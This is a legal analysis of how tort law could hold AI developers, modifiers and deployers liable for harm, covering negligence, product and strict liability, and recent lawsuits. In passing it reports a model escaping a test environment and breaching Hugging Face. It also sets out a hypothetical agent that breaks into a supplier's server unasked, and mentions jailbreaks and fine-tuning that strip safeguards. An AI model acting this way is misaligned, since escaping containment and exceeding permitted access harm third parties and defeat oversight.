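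Causation is usually the hardest element to prove against a developer that did not deploy the model. The family of someone killed in an attack must show that the attacker used the developer's model and could not have carried out the attack without it. The family must also show that the developer's carelessness led to the death. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the family must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model.

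Courts sometimes relax these requirements. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This would help the family prove that the skipped test led to the harm, but not which model was involved. A developer that sells access through an API can log what customers do, but it has no such record when people use published weights. As Ramakrishnan admits, that gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, the riskier form of release. He expects judges to be lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), however, predicts long disputes over proof.

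### Negligence and the price of a precaution

A jury in a negligence case decides what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's place. One formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, makes this exact. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this definition, and many juries never hear of it, but it shows what a negligence claim depends on.

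When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction. Suppose that a filter against cyberattacks costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.6%. The expected saving is:

(0.01 − 0.006) × $10 billion = $40 million

The filter saves twice what it costs, so omitting it is unreasonable.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, however. The experts on both sides might agree that the filter removes 40% of the risk but disagree about how large the risk is.

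| Yearly chance without the filter | Yearly chance with it | Expected harm avoided | Is it negligent to omit a $20 million filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | $4 million | No |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | $20 million | Borderline |
| 1% | 0.6% | $40 million | Yes |
| 5% | 3% | $200 million | Yes |

The developer's expert could honestly defend the first row and the family's expert the last, because there is no long record of such disasters to check either estimate against. This uncertainty does not automatically excuse the developer. A jury that considered 0.1% and 5% equally likely should use the average, 2.55%, and the filter would then avoid $102 million of expected harm. But the jury would have no reason to give the two estimates equal weight. The family also bears the burden of proof, so if the jury cannot decide, the developer wins.

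The burden, B, includes the value of any legitimate work the filter blocks as well as the filter's price. If the filter blocks legitimate security research worth $30 million a year, B rises to $50 million and omitting the filter is reasonable. Ramakrishnan considers this a major advantage of negligence, because courts can consider benefits to people other than the developer. It is a disadvantage for victims, because the developer of a general-purpose model can always point to many benefits.

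Industry standards may give a jury firmer evidence than probabilities can. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge a defendant by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. Ignoring a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could therefore count against a developer even if most of its competitors ignored it too.

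*Operational Agency* (2026) points out that a developer's own safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what it knew or could have foreseen. Since Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with chemical and biological weapons, it would struggle to argue in court that such misuse was unforeseeable. Because this evidence can be used against them, companies also have a reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan thinks any form of liability has this effect, and that regulators should therefore require developers to look for dangers before anyone is hurt.

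### When someone else commits the crime

A developer is responsible only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen, though it need not have foreseen the particular victim or criminal. But a deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, and the law then treats the criminal alone as responsible.

The most important exception is in the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. If a defendant's conduct was negligent because a crime was likely, that crime does not release the defendant from liability. A laboratory that has to lock up a poison because someone might steal it can still be liable if it fails to do so and a thief uses the poison to harm someone. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to anthrax and recognised a duty to guard against its theft and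 criminal use. The case is a close precedent for claims against a developer that carelessly stores the weights of a dangerous model.

The exception is much less help to people harmed through a model's ordinary capabilities. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Teaching is not careless just because some students will misuse what they learn. The hospital case falls between these two. The family's claim would be strong if the developer knew that its model could attack networks and sold unrestricted access to anyone, but weak if the model merely explained how networks work.

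Jailbreaks raise the same problem. A developer might argue that a user who defeats its safeguards breaks the chain of causation, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. But the sophistication of a jailbreak seems more relevant to breach than to causation. Developers build safeguards because they expect people to attack them, so they should foresee jailbreaks. If the attack took an expert a month, the victim's main difficulty is showing that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped it.

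### Product liability

A business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product is liable for the injuries and property damage the defect causes. If a single item has a manufacturing defect, such as a badly fitted brake, the maker is liable however careful its factory was. A whole product line may also have a defective design or lack an adequate warning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" product liability for these defects has drifted towards negligence. The victim has to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design or should have given a better warning. Most claims about AI models would concern design or warnings, because a dangerous tendency normally affects every copy of a model.

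Courts have not settled whether a model is a product or a service, and the few that have faced related questions have disagreed. Even if a model is a product, the developer must have sold or distributed it, and Ramakrishnan finds the largest gaps in this requirement. Selling access to the public fits it reasonably well. Publishing weights may count as commercial distribution if a company does it to promote its other business, but almost certainly does not if the developer had no commercial motive. The same file could therefore expose one publisher to product liability and not another, although it is equally dangerous in both cases.

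A developer also doesn't sell a model when a thief takes the weights, when it lends a copy to an outside tester or when its own staff use the model. The last case arose in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Product liability would not cover such an escape, but negligence could cover it and all the other cases.

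This is a strong reason not to rely on product liability alone, but not a reason to reject it where it applies. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability could mislead juries. One worry is that the law focuses on what customers expect. He cites a case in which someone turned fertiliser into a weapon, and a court dismissed the victims' claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. This focus is a serious problem for people like the hospital patient, who was never a customer.

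Ramakrishnan also worries that jurors would examine the finished model and neglect how the company tested and monitored it. A developer does not design a model's weights the way an engineer designs a brake, and if human reviewers miss signs of abuse, the model itself may have no defect. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey has replied that a victim can use a developer's choices about data and testing as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but predicts that jurors would still misjudge their importance. He bases this prediction on the wording of jury instructions, not on studies of how jurors behave, so it is less persuasive than his point about gaps.

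A victim might want to bring both claims because of one of those instructions. In California, once a victim has shown that a product's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the jurors in the filter example could not decide whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%, the family would lose its negligence claim but could win on product liability.

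### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law applies strict liability to activities that are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. For example, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* argues that strict liability suits AI, partly because AI's creators admit that they do not know everything it can do.

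In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) uses OpenAI's July accident as an example. OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, the model breached at least four services, and the company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied liability for ultrahazardous activities only to those that threaten physical harm, rather than data theft or financial loss.

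Another obstacle is that courts generally impose strict liability on the person who uses a dangerous thing, not the company that sold it. For instance, they have held that selling guns is not abnormally dangerous because the danger comes from misuse. A developer that tests a hacking model on its own computers resembles a company that blasts with dynamite, so strict liability fits the OpenAI accident fairly well. If a customer used the model to attack a hospital, the developer would be more like the company that sold the dynamite and would probably not be strictly liable.

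Ramakrishnan also objects that, under the more recent Third Restatement, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and dangerous models are spreading quickly. The objection is more convincing for using AI models than for training them, since only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Ramakrishnan objects on policy grounds that strict liability would make developers too cautious. A company that had to pay whenever someone misused its answer about safe doses of a medicine would train its model to refuse such questions, even though most people ask them for good reasons. This argument is persuasive against strict liability for everything a model does, but weaker against a rule that covers only rare abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. He replies that courts would struggle to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, especially in cybersecurity. They would,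 but developers already have to draw similar lines when deciding which requests their models should refuse.

He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes, and the possible harm is $200 billion. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the developer's expected loss of assets, assuming that the developer cares only about money and that courts make no mistakes.

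| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's total under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
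| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, because a safer one costs the developer more than it saves. Negligence works better if courts require the advanced programme, because the developer can avoid all liability by spending $50 million. So far the example supports Ramakrishnan. But the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and avoids another $800 million of expected harm. If courts required that, the developer would choose the basic programme and accept the risk of bankruptcy. In this example, negligence is better than strict liability only if courts demand less care than the danger justifies.

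Gabriel Weil, a law professor, prefers strict liability for a different reason. A plaintiff claiming negligence normally identifies a precaution that the defendant should have taken, so Weil argues that the claim fails when no known precaution would have prevented a model's unexpected behaviour. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That answers Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model. But few victims could meet this standard if millions of people use the model harmlessly.

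### Treating the model like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI models. It fits best when a company runs its own agent, for example to sell its services online. It is a poor fit for training a model, because someone else usually uses the finished model. Ramakrishnan compares the developer of a published model to a charity that gives a young person job training. The charity is not liable if that person later injures someone while working for another organisation.

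The comparison with employees also depends on how independently a system works. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply product liability or strict liability to harm from a defect in a tool-like system. A system with extended authority to plan can be closer to an independent contractor, and in one of the paper's cases this makes the developer liable.

Vicarious liability requires the model to have done something that would be a tort if a person did it. This is easy to judge when a model hires a hitman, but harder when a model is careless, because courts would need a standard for a reasonable model. They could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, but if nearly all doctors relied on the same model, its own error rate would become the standard. A model might also behave reasonably when its developer does not. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells a user that a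 poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The developer should presumably be liable if it chose the database carelessly, whether or not it was reasonable for the model to rely on it. These are good reasons not to replace negligence with vicarious liability, though a victim could still benefit from having both.

Ramakrishnan proposes extending negligence law so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. This would help most with fraud. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a stranger out of money, the stranger has no claim under ordinary negligence law, because the developer had no duty to prevent purely financial loss. An employer would be liable if a human sales agent committed the same fraud at work. There is some precedent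 for the extension. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim pursue a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial.

His other proposed reform would let a jury infer that the developer was careless from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. Judges already allow a similar inference for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence.

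Both reforms deal mainly with models that misbehave. They would do little for the family of someone poisoned by a person who used a chemistry study aid. If the user asked an innocent-sounding question and the model answered it correctly, nothing malfunctioned and the model did nothing wrongful. The family would still have to prove what the developer should have done differently, and that doing it would have saved the victim.

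## How responsibility divides between developer, modifier, deployer and user

A court that finds a developer careless must still decide how much responsibility the deployer, the user and anyone who modified the model should bear. A sensible starting point is to divide responsibility according to each party's ability to prevent the harm. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) makes the same argument about regulation, saying that it works better the more precisely policymakers identify the party best placed to prevent a harm.

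Often no single party is best placed to ensure safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer of the underlying model cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. Laufer therefore thinks policymakers should ask what each company needs to contribute to safety.

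### What each party can know and control

| Party | What it can know | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Results of its own tests; requests sent through its interface | Training, safeguards and security; access, until the weights are public |
| Modifier | What it changed and why, but often little about how the original model was made | Its own changes, and tests of the result |
| Deployer | The product's purpose, customers and complaints | Instructions, tools, human review and withdrawal of the product |
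| User | Their own intentions | Their own requests, and what they do with the answers |

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Benefit seems the weakest of these criteria, because a developer also earns money from customers whose misuse it could not detect. Control is more useful, but it changes over time, since a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control.

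### A criminal using the developer's interface

Suppose a criminal buys access to a model directly from its developer and spends three weeks using it to break into a hospital's network. The criminal is most to blame. But the developer held the weights throughout, could see every request and could have closed the account at any time. If its monitoring system flagged the account in the first week and nobody looked, the developer could easily have prevented the harm.

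The argument against holding the developer responsible is that it could see the requests but not their purpose. A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to look for flaws in the same program, and attackers can split their work into innocent-looking pieces, as outside testers did with Fable 5.1. A developer that had to pay for every attacker it missed would have a reason to read and keep far more of its customers' conversations. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) similarly warns that duties to monitor customers could encourage widespread surveillance and long storage of chat logs.

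The developer should be held responsible for missing warning signs that a reasonable monitoring system would have caught. Three weeks of attacks on one hospital would probably produce such signs, but a single ambiguous question would not.

### A stranger who removes the safeguards from published weights

In the second case, the developer publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A stranger deliberately removes this safety feature by fine-tuning the model, then uses the altered version against the hospital. The developer could neither see this happen nor stop it. Teichmann notes that the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for openly released models for this reason, and that the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model.

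That reasoning is sound for duties a developer can no longer perform, such as monitoring users, but it does not excuse the decision to publish, which the developer controlled completely. If courts looked only at control after release, a company could escape responsibility by giving control away. The stranger's conduct was also easy to foresee. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its abilities.

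A developer that publishes weights should expect people to use the model without its safeguards, and courts should judge the decision to publish on that basis. The developer deserves a large share of the blame if its own tests showed that the model could attack hospital networks without its safeguards, and no comparable model was already freely available. It deserves little if the model was harmless without its safeguards and someone else trained it to attack networks. Some proposals would go further and create special liability for publishing weights.

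### A business that gives medical advice against the terms

Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers to offer medical advice unless a clinician reviews it. A start-up ignores the ban and sells a symptom checker without this review, and a patient takes a dangerous dose. The start-up, as the deployer, has most of the responsibility because it chose the purpose, knew that its customers were patients, and could have hired someone to check the answers. Hacker and Holweg (2025) argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the developer of a base model generally cannot be liable for risks that come solely from how a customer applies it. They make an exception for a developer that fails to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

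The exception should probably be wider, because a ban that nobody enforces prevents very little. If almost all of the start-up's requests were patients' questions about symptoms, and the developer kept collecting fees for a year, the developer had the information and the power to act. A developer that advertises its model's scores on medical exams would also struggle to claim that it didn't foresee medical use.

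To find the source of a bad answer, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model and giving it the same request. Because a model's answers vary, investigators would have to repeat the test many times. Suppose the base model recommends the dangerous dose in 20 of 1,000 trials and the start-up's version does so in 120. The start-up's changes then account for about 100 of the 120 errors. Nobody could be certain what caused the error that hurt this patient, but the odds would be five to one that it was the start-up's changes.

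Even if the base model made the same error every time, the start-up could still be careless for selling medical advice without checking it.

### An agent that harms an outsider without being told to

A company asks an AI agent to recover a lost file. The agent finds that a supplier has a copy, breaks into the supplier's server and damages it. Nobody asked it to break in, so there is no criminal user to blame.

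This is the strongest of the four cases for holding the developer responsible. The agent's disposition to break into a server probably came from its training, which only the developer controlled. The developer can test for this behaviour and correct it for every customer at once, but a customer using the model through an interface usually cannot retrain it.

The deployer, however, decided which passwords and tools the agent had and whether a person had to approve its actions. An agent that could not connect to outside networks would never have reached the supplier. Teichmann assigns real-time oversight to the deployer because the developer cannot ensure that anyone is watching. The developer also cannot test its model in every company's computer system.

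Evidence from other customers would help divide the blame. If the model has broken into servers at many companies under ordinary settings, the fault is probably in the model. If it happened only at a company that gave the agent administrator passwords and told it to finish the job no matter what, the deployer should bear more of the blame. A developer that learns of the first few break-ins and changes nothing becomes more responsible for the later ones.

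### When modification should shift responsibility

Williams and colleagues count people as modifiers even if they don't change a model's weights and only build software that lets it act as an agent. Many of the more than 900,000 models that Hugging Face reportedly hosted by early 2025 were apparently altered versions of others.

A modifier can increase risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable. Williams and colleagues report research in which most of the techniques studied improved test performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier can also weaken safeguards by accident. In one study, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. A modifier who had access to the model only through an interface might not notice the change. But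 Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

They propose a test for deciding which modifiers a regulator should cover:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, they do not cover the modifier either.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly change the safeguards in a significant way? If so, the rules apply.
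3. If not, did the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk? If so, the rules also apply.

Reasons to believe this could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computation. A modifier covered by the rules would have to register and then show either that its changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

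Williams and colleagues designed the test for regulation, but its emphasis on what the modifier knew would also suit a negligence claim. The computation criterion is less useful. Williams and colleagues suggest it might start at 10% of the threshold for covering the original model. If that threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP without meeting the criterion, more than a thousand times what the small firm in the earlier chemistry example used for fine-tuning. That firm would fall under the rules only if it knew it had weakened the safeguards or had some other reason to expect danger.

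Hacker and Holweg also combine a computation threshold with a test of whether the change creates or increases a risk, mainly to decide when EU law should treat a modifier as a new provider or manufacturer. They observe that the more a company customises a model, the more its changes influence the output. This is true in general, but the amount of customisation can be a misleading guide to the danger in a particular case. A company might spend months training a model to write like its lawyers without making it more dangerous, while someone else could remove the model's refusals in an afternoon. Some important changes do not alter the weights. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a maintenance assistant endangers workers because it looks up outdated manuals.

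Responsibility should shift from the developer to the modifier to the extent that the modification contributed to the harm and the modifier could have known that it would. A modifier who knowingly removes safeguards should bear most of the blame for harm those safeguards would have prevented. One who weakens safeguards by accident should bear less, especially if the developer knew that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken them and gave no warning.

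A modifier's carelessness should not automatically excuse the developer either. Williams and colleagues want developers to consider how others might alter their models and to add safeguards where feasible. They also point out that if rules bind only the original developer, it could avoid them by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data the developer is not allowed to use itself.

### A safety minimum that binds only one company

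A rule that makes one company more careful can make another less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to study this effect. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

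The game has two players, a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model for a market such as healthcare. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety, knowing how the specialist will respond. The specialist can make the product safer still before selling it, and the companies share the revenue. Each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The full game also includes investment in performance.

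An earlier version, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), works through a simple example that considers only safety. In it, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The table applies its formulas to five possible rules, assuming the companies always split the revenue equally.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
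|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Requiring the specialist to reach at least 0.49 makes the final product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeds that minimum. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so it stops investing in safety and keeps half the revenue. The specialist then does all the safety work for almost no profit.

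The drop can be larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.4 makes the product 20% less safe. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more from the less safe product than it would save. A minimum for the developer alone never lowers safety in this way.

When the rule requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. The companies could have agreed to this themselves, but the rule makes the specialist's promise credible. Without it, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised once the developer had invested.

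The third row of the table complicates the case for regulating both companies, because a strict minimum for the specialist alone also doubles safety. But the developer then takes all the profit. In this example, the advantage of binding both is that the specialist can stay in business comfortably. Yildirim's headline is therefore too broad, since the danger comes from a weak minimum that falls mainly on the specialist, not from weak regulation in general.

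The model also leaves out much of what matters in the four cases. It assumes that safer products earn more, which may be true when the customer is the person at risk, but a customer may pay nothing extra to protect a stranger in a hospital. The specialist can add to safety but cannot reduce it, so the model does not cover someone who removes the safeguards from published weights, a problem Laufer and colleagues leave to further work. Laufer writes in the Fast Company article that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability would work better than audits or taxes. Still, the model gives a good reason not to hold deployers alone to a modest standard of care while excusing developers.

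### Terms of use and indemnities

Companies can also divide the cost of liability between themselves by contract. A developer's terms of use may forbid dangerous uses or certain modifications. If a customer breaks these terms, the developer can end the customer's access and perhaps sue. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to reimburse the other for specified claims. Williams and colleagues note that such a clause can favour either side. A deployer might promise to cover claims arising from its product, or a developer might promise to cover those arising from defects in its model.

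A contract of this kind does not bind the victim, so the hospital patient, who never agreed to the developer's terms, can still sue the developer. If the developer has to pay $10 million and has an indemnity from the deployer, it can claim the money from the deployer afterwards, but the indemnity is worth nothing if the deployer is bankrupt.

Terms of use can also hurt the developer in court. A ban on unsupervised medical advice is evidence that the customer misused the model, but it also shows that the developer foresaw the misuse. A jury might then ask what the developer did to enforce the ban.

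Indemnities can improve safety when they move the cost to the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A symptom-checker company, for example, should pay for harm caused by its failure to hire a clinician. But a large developer may be able to insist that a small customer cover every claim, including those over flaws only the developer could have found. The developer would then have less reason to look for those flaws, much like the developer in the game when only the specialist faces a minimum.

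### When the deployer and user cannot pay

Suppose a court finds that a victim suffered $10 million of harm and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 20% to the user. If all three can pay, they end up paying $3 million, $5 million and $2 million. If the deployer and the user are insolvent, how much the developer pays depends on the liability rule.

Consider a victim who is owed $10 million, where the developer's share is $3 million, the deployer's is $5 million and the user's is $2 million, but the deployer and user have no money. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the developer pays $3 million and the victim goes without the other $7 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the three, so the developer may have to pay up to $10 million. It can claim the other two shares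 from the deployer and user, but they can't pay.

American states differ on which rule they use. Some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share is above a set level, such as half. In those states, the developer in this example would owe $3 million. Under the Third Restatement, a defendant whose fault was failing to protect someone from a particular deliberate wrong must cover the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If the user was a criminal whom the developer should have stopped, the developer would owe $5 million.

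| Rule | Developer pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $3 million | $7 million |
| Developer also covers the criminal's share | $5 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10 million | Nothing, if the developer pays in full |

The main objection to joint and several liability is that a party with 30% of the responsibility may have to pay 100% of the damages because it is the only one with money. Victims would have a reason to look for some small fault by the developer in every case, and developers might refuse to serve start-ups that could not pay their share of damages. The argument in favour is that someone has to bear the missing $7 million, and the victim, who did nothing wrong, should be the last to do so.

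Joint and several liability can also give the developer a better reason to take precautions. Suppose that a $5 million safeguard would certainly prevent a $10 million harm, so it is worth buying, and that the developer expects the other liable parties to be insolvent. Under separate shares, the developer would save $2 million by leaving the safeguard out and paying its $3 million share. Under joint and several liability, it would have to pay the full $10 million, so leaving the safeguard out would lose it $5 million.

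The developer could also reduce its exposure by choosing its customers more carefully. If it had required the deployer to carry $5 million of insurance for such claims, it could have recovered the deployer's share and paid only $5 million itself. An insurer might also have refused to cover a symptom checker with no clinician.

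## What courts and statutes already say about developers' liability

By early December 2026, no reported American verdict had held a developer liable for physical harm involving an AI model. Most of the rulings come from an early stage, when a judge assumes the complaint is true and considers only whether the law would allow the claim. A plaintiff who gets past that stage still has to prove the facts. The European Union's new product liability law, which applies from 9 December, is more definite.

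### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI, mainly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. Its order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is still the most detailed American ruling on a chatbot maker's liability.

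The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. The judge treated it as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within the app. Courts have long refused to treat the content of books and video games as a product. This distinction makes a product liability claim harder for someone injured because a model gave a criminal dangerous instructions, since the harm comes from the information. The victim would have to argue that the missing safeguard was the defect.

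On the negligence claim, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A separate claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress failed.

The claim against Google matters most for developers whose models other companies deploy, because Google neither made nor distributed the app. The start-up's founders had previously worked on language models at Google. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, which later supplied the computing power to run it. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and doing so made the product defective. The judge thought Garcia's allegations were sufficient, but added that they would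 not have been if the start-up had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. She relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models and on computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. A developer that sells the same access to every customer would have a better defence to that claim, because routine services do not count as substantial help, but it could still be liable for a defective component.

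No appeals court has reviewed these conclusions. The court refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. No jury considered whether Google had supplied the model, and other judges are free to disagree with the order.

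### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Proving this would help them show that a safer design was available.

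In February 2026 the court brought *Raine* and eleven similar cases together under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By July there were about two dozen suits, some also against Microsoft, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers in August, but none of these steps decided whether OpenAI is liable.

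OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot in these cases, so even a verdict for the Raines would leave open what a developer owes when another company deploys its model.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. A state that sues over misleading claims can often avoid proving that a model caused a particular injury. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and that claim could cover harm from a model the company never released.

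### Victims who never used the model

Three suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are much closer to the misuse that worries supporters of licensing. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss all three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its arguments that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

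No ruling on these motions had been reported by early December. If the judge accepts the argument about factual information, the family of someone poisoned with help from a chemistry study aid would face the same objection. A narrower ruling that OpenAI had no warning of this particular attack would hinder future claims much less.

Another group of cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court, and both estates allege that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state case went ahead, according to the Daily Journal (2026), but that ruling was only procedural. The claim by Adams's estate is the more important one for developers' liability because it concerns a death caused by another person's crime.

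A court can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked for several weeks, at the request of a former girlfriend who feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so this was easy to do. The judge also told OpenAI to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

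### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The protection clearly covers users' posts, but when a chatbot writes a new sentence, it is hard to say that anyone other than the company running it provided it. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" did not extend to AI-generated content.

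Developers can argue that a model is a neutral tool whose output depends on what the user requests. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter make a similar argument about AI tools for writing advertisements, which work the same way whether or not the advertiser has a lawful purpose. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), however, a federal court in California found that such tools might contribute enough to an advertisement for Meta to lose its legal protection, and left the question to be decided on the facts. The neutral-tool argument is weaker still for a chatbot, because users ask it questions when they do not know what the answer should say. It is strongest when the chatbot only repeats a web page.

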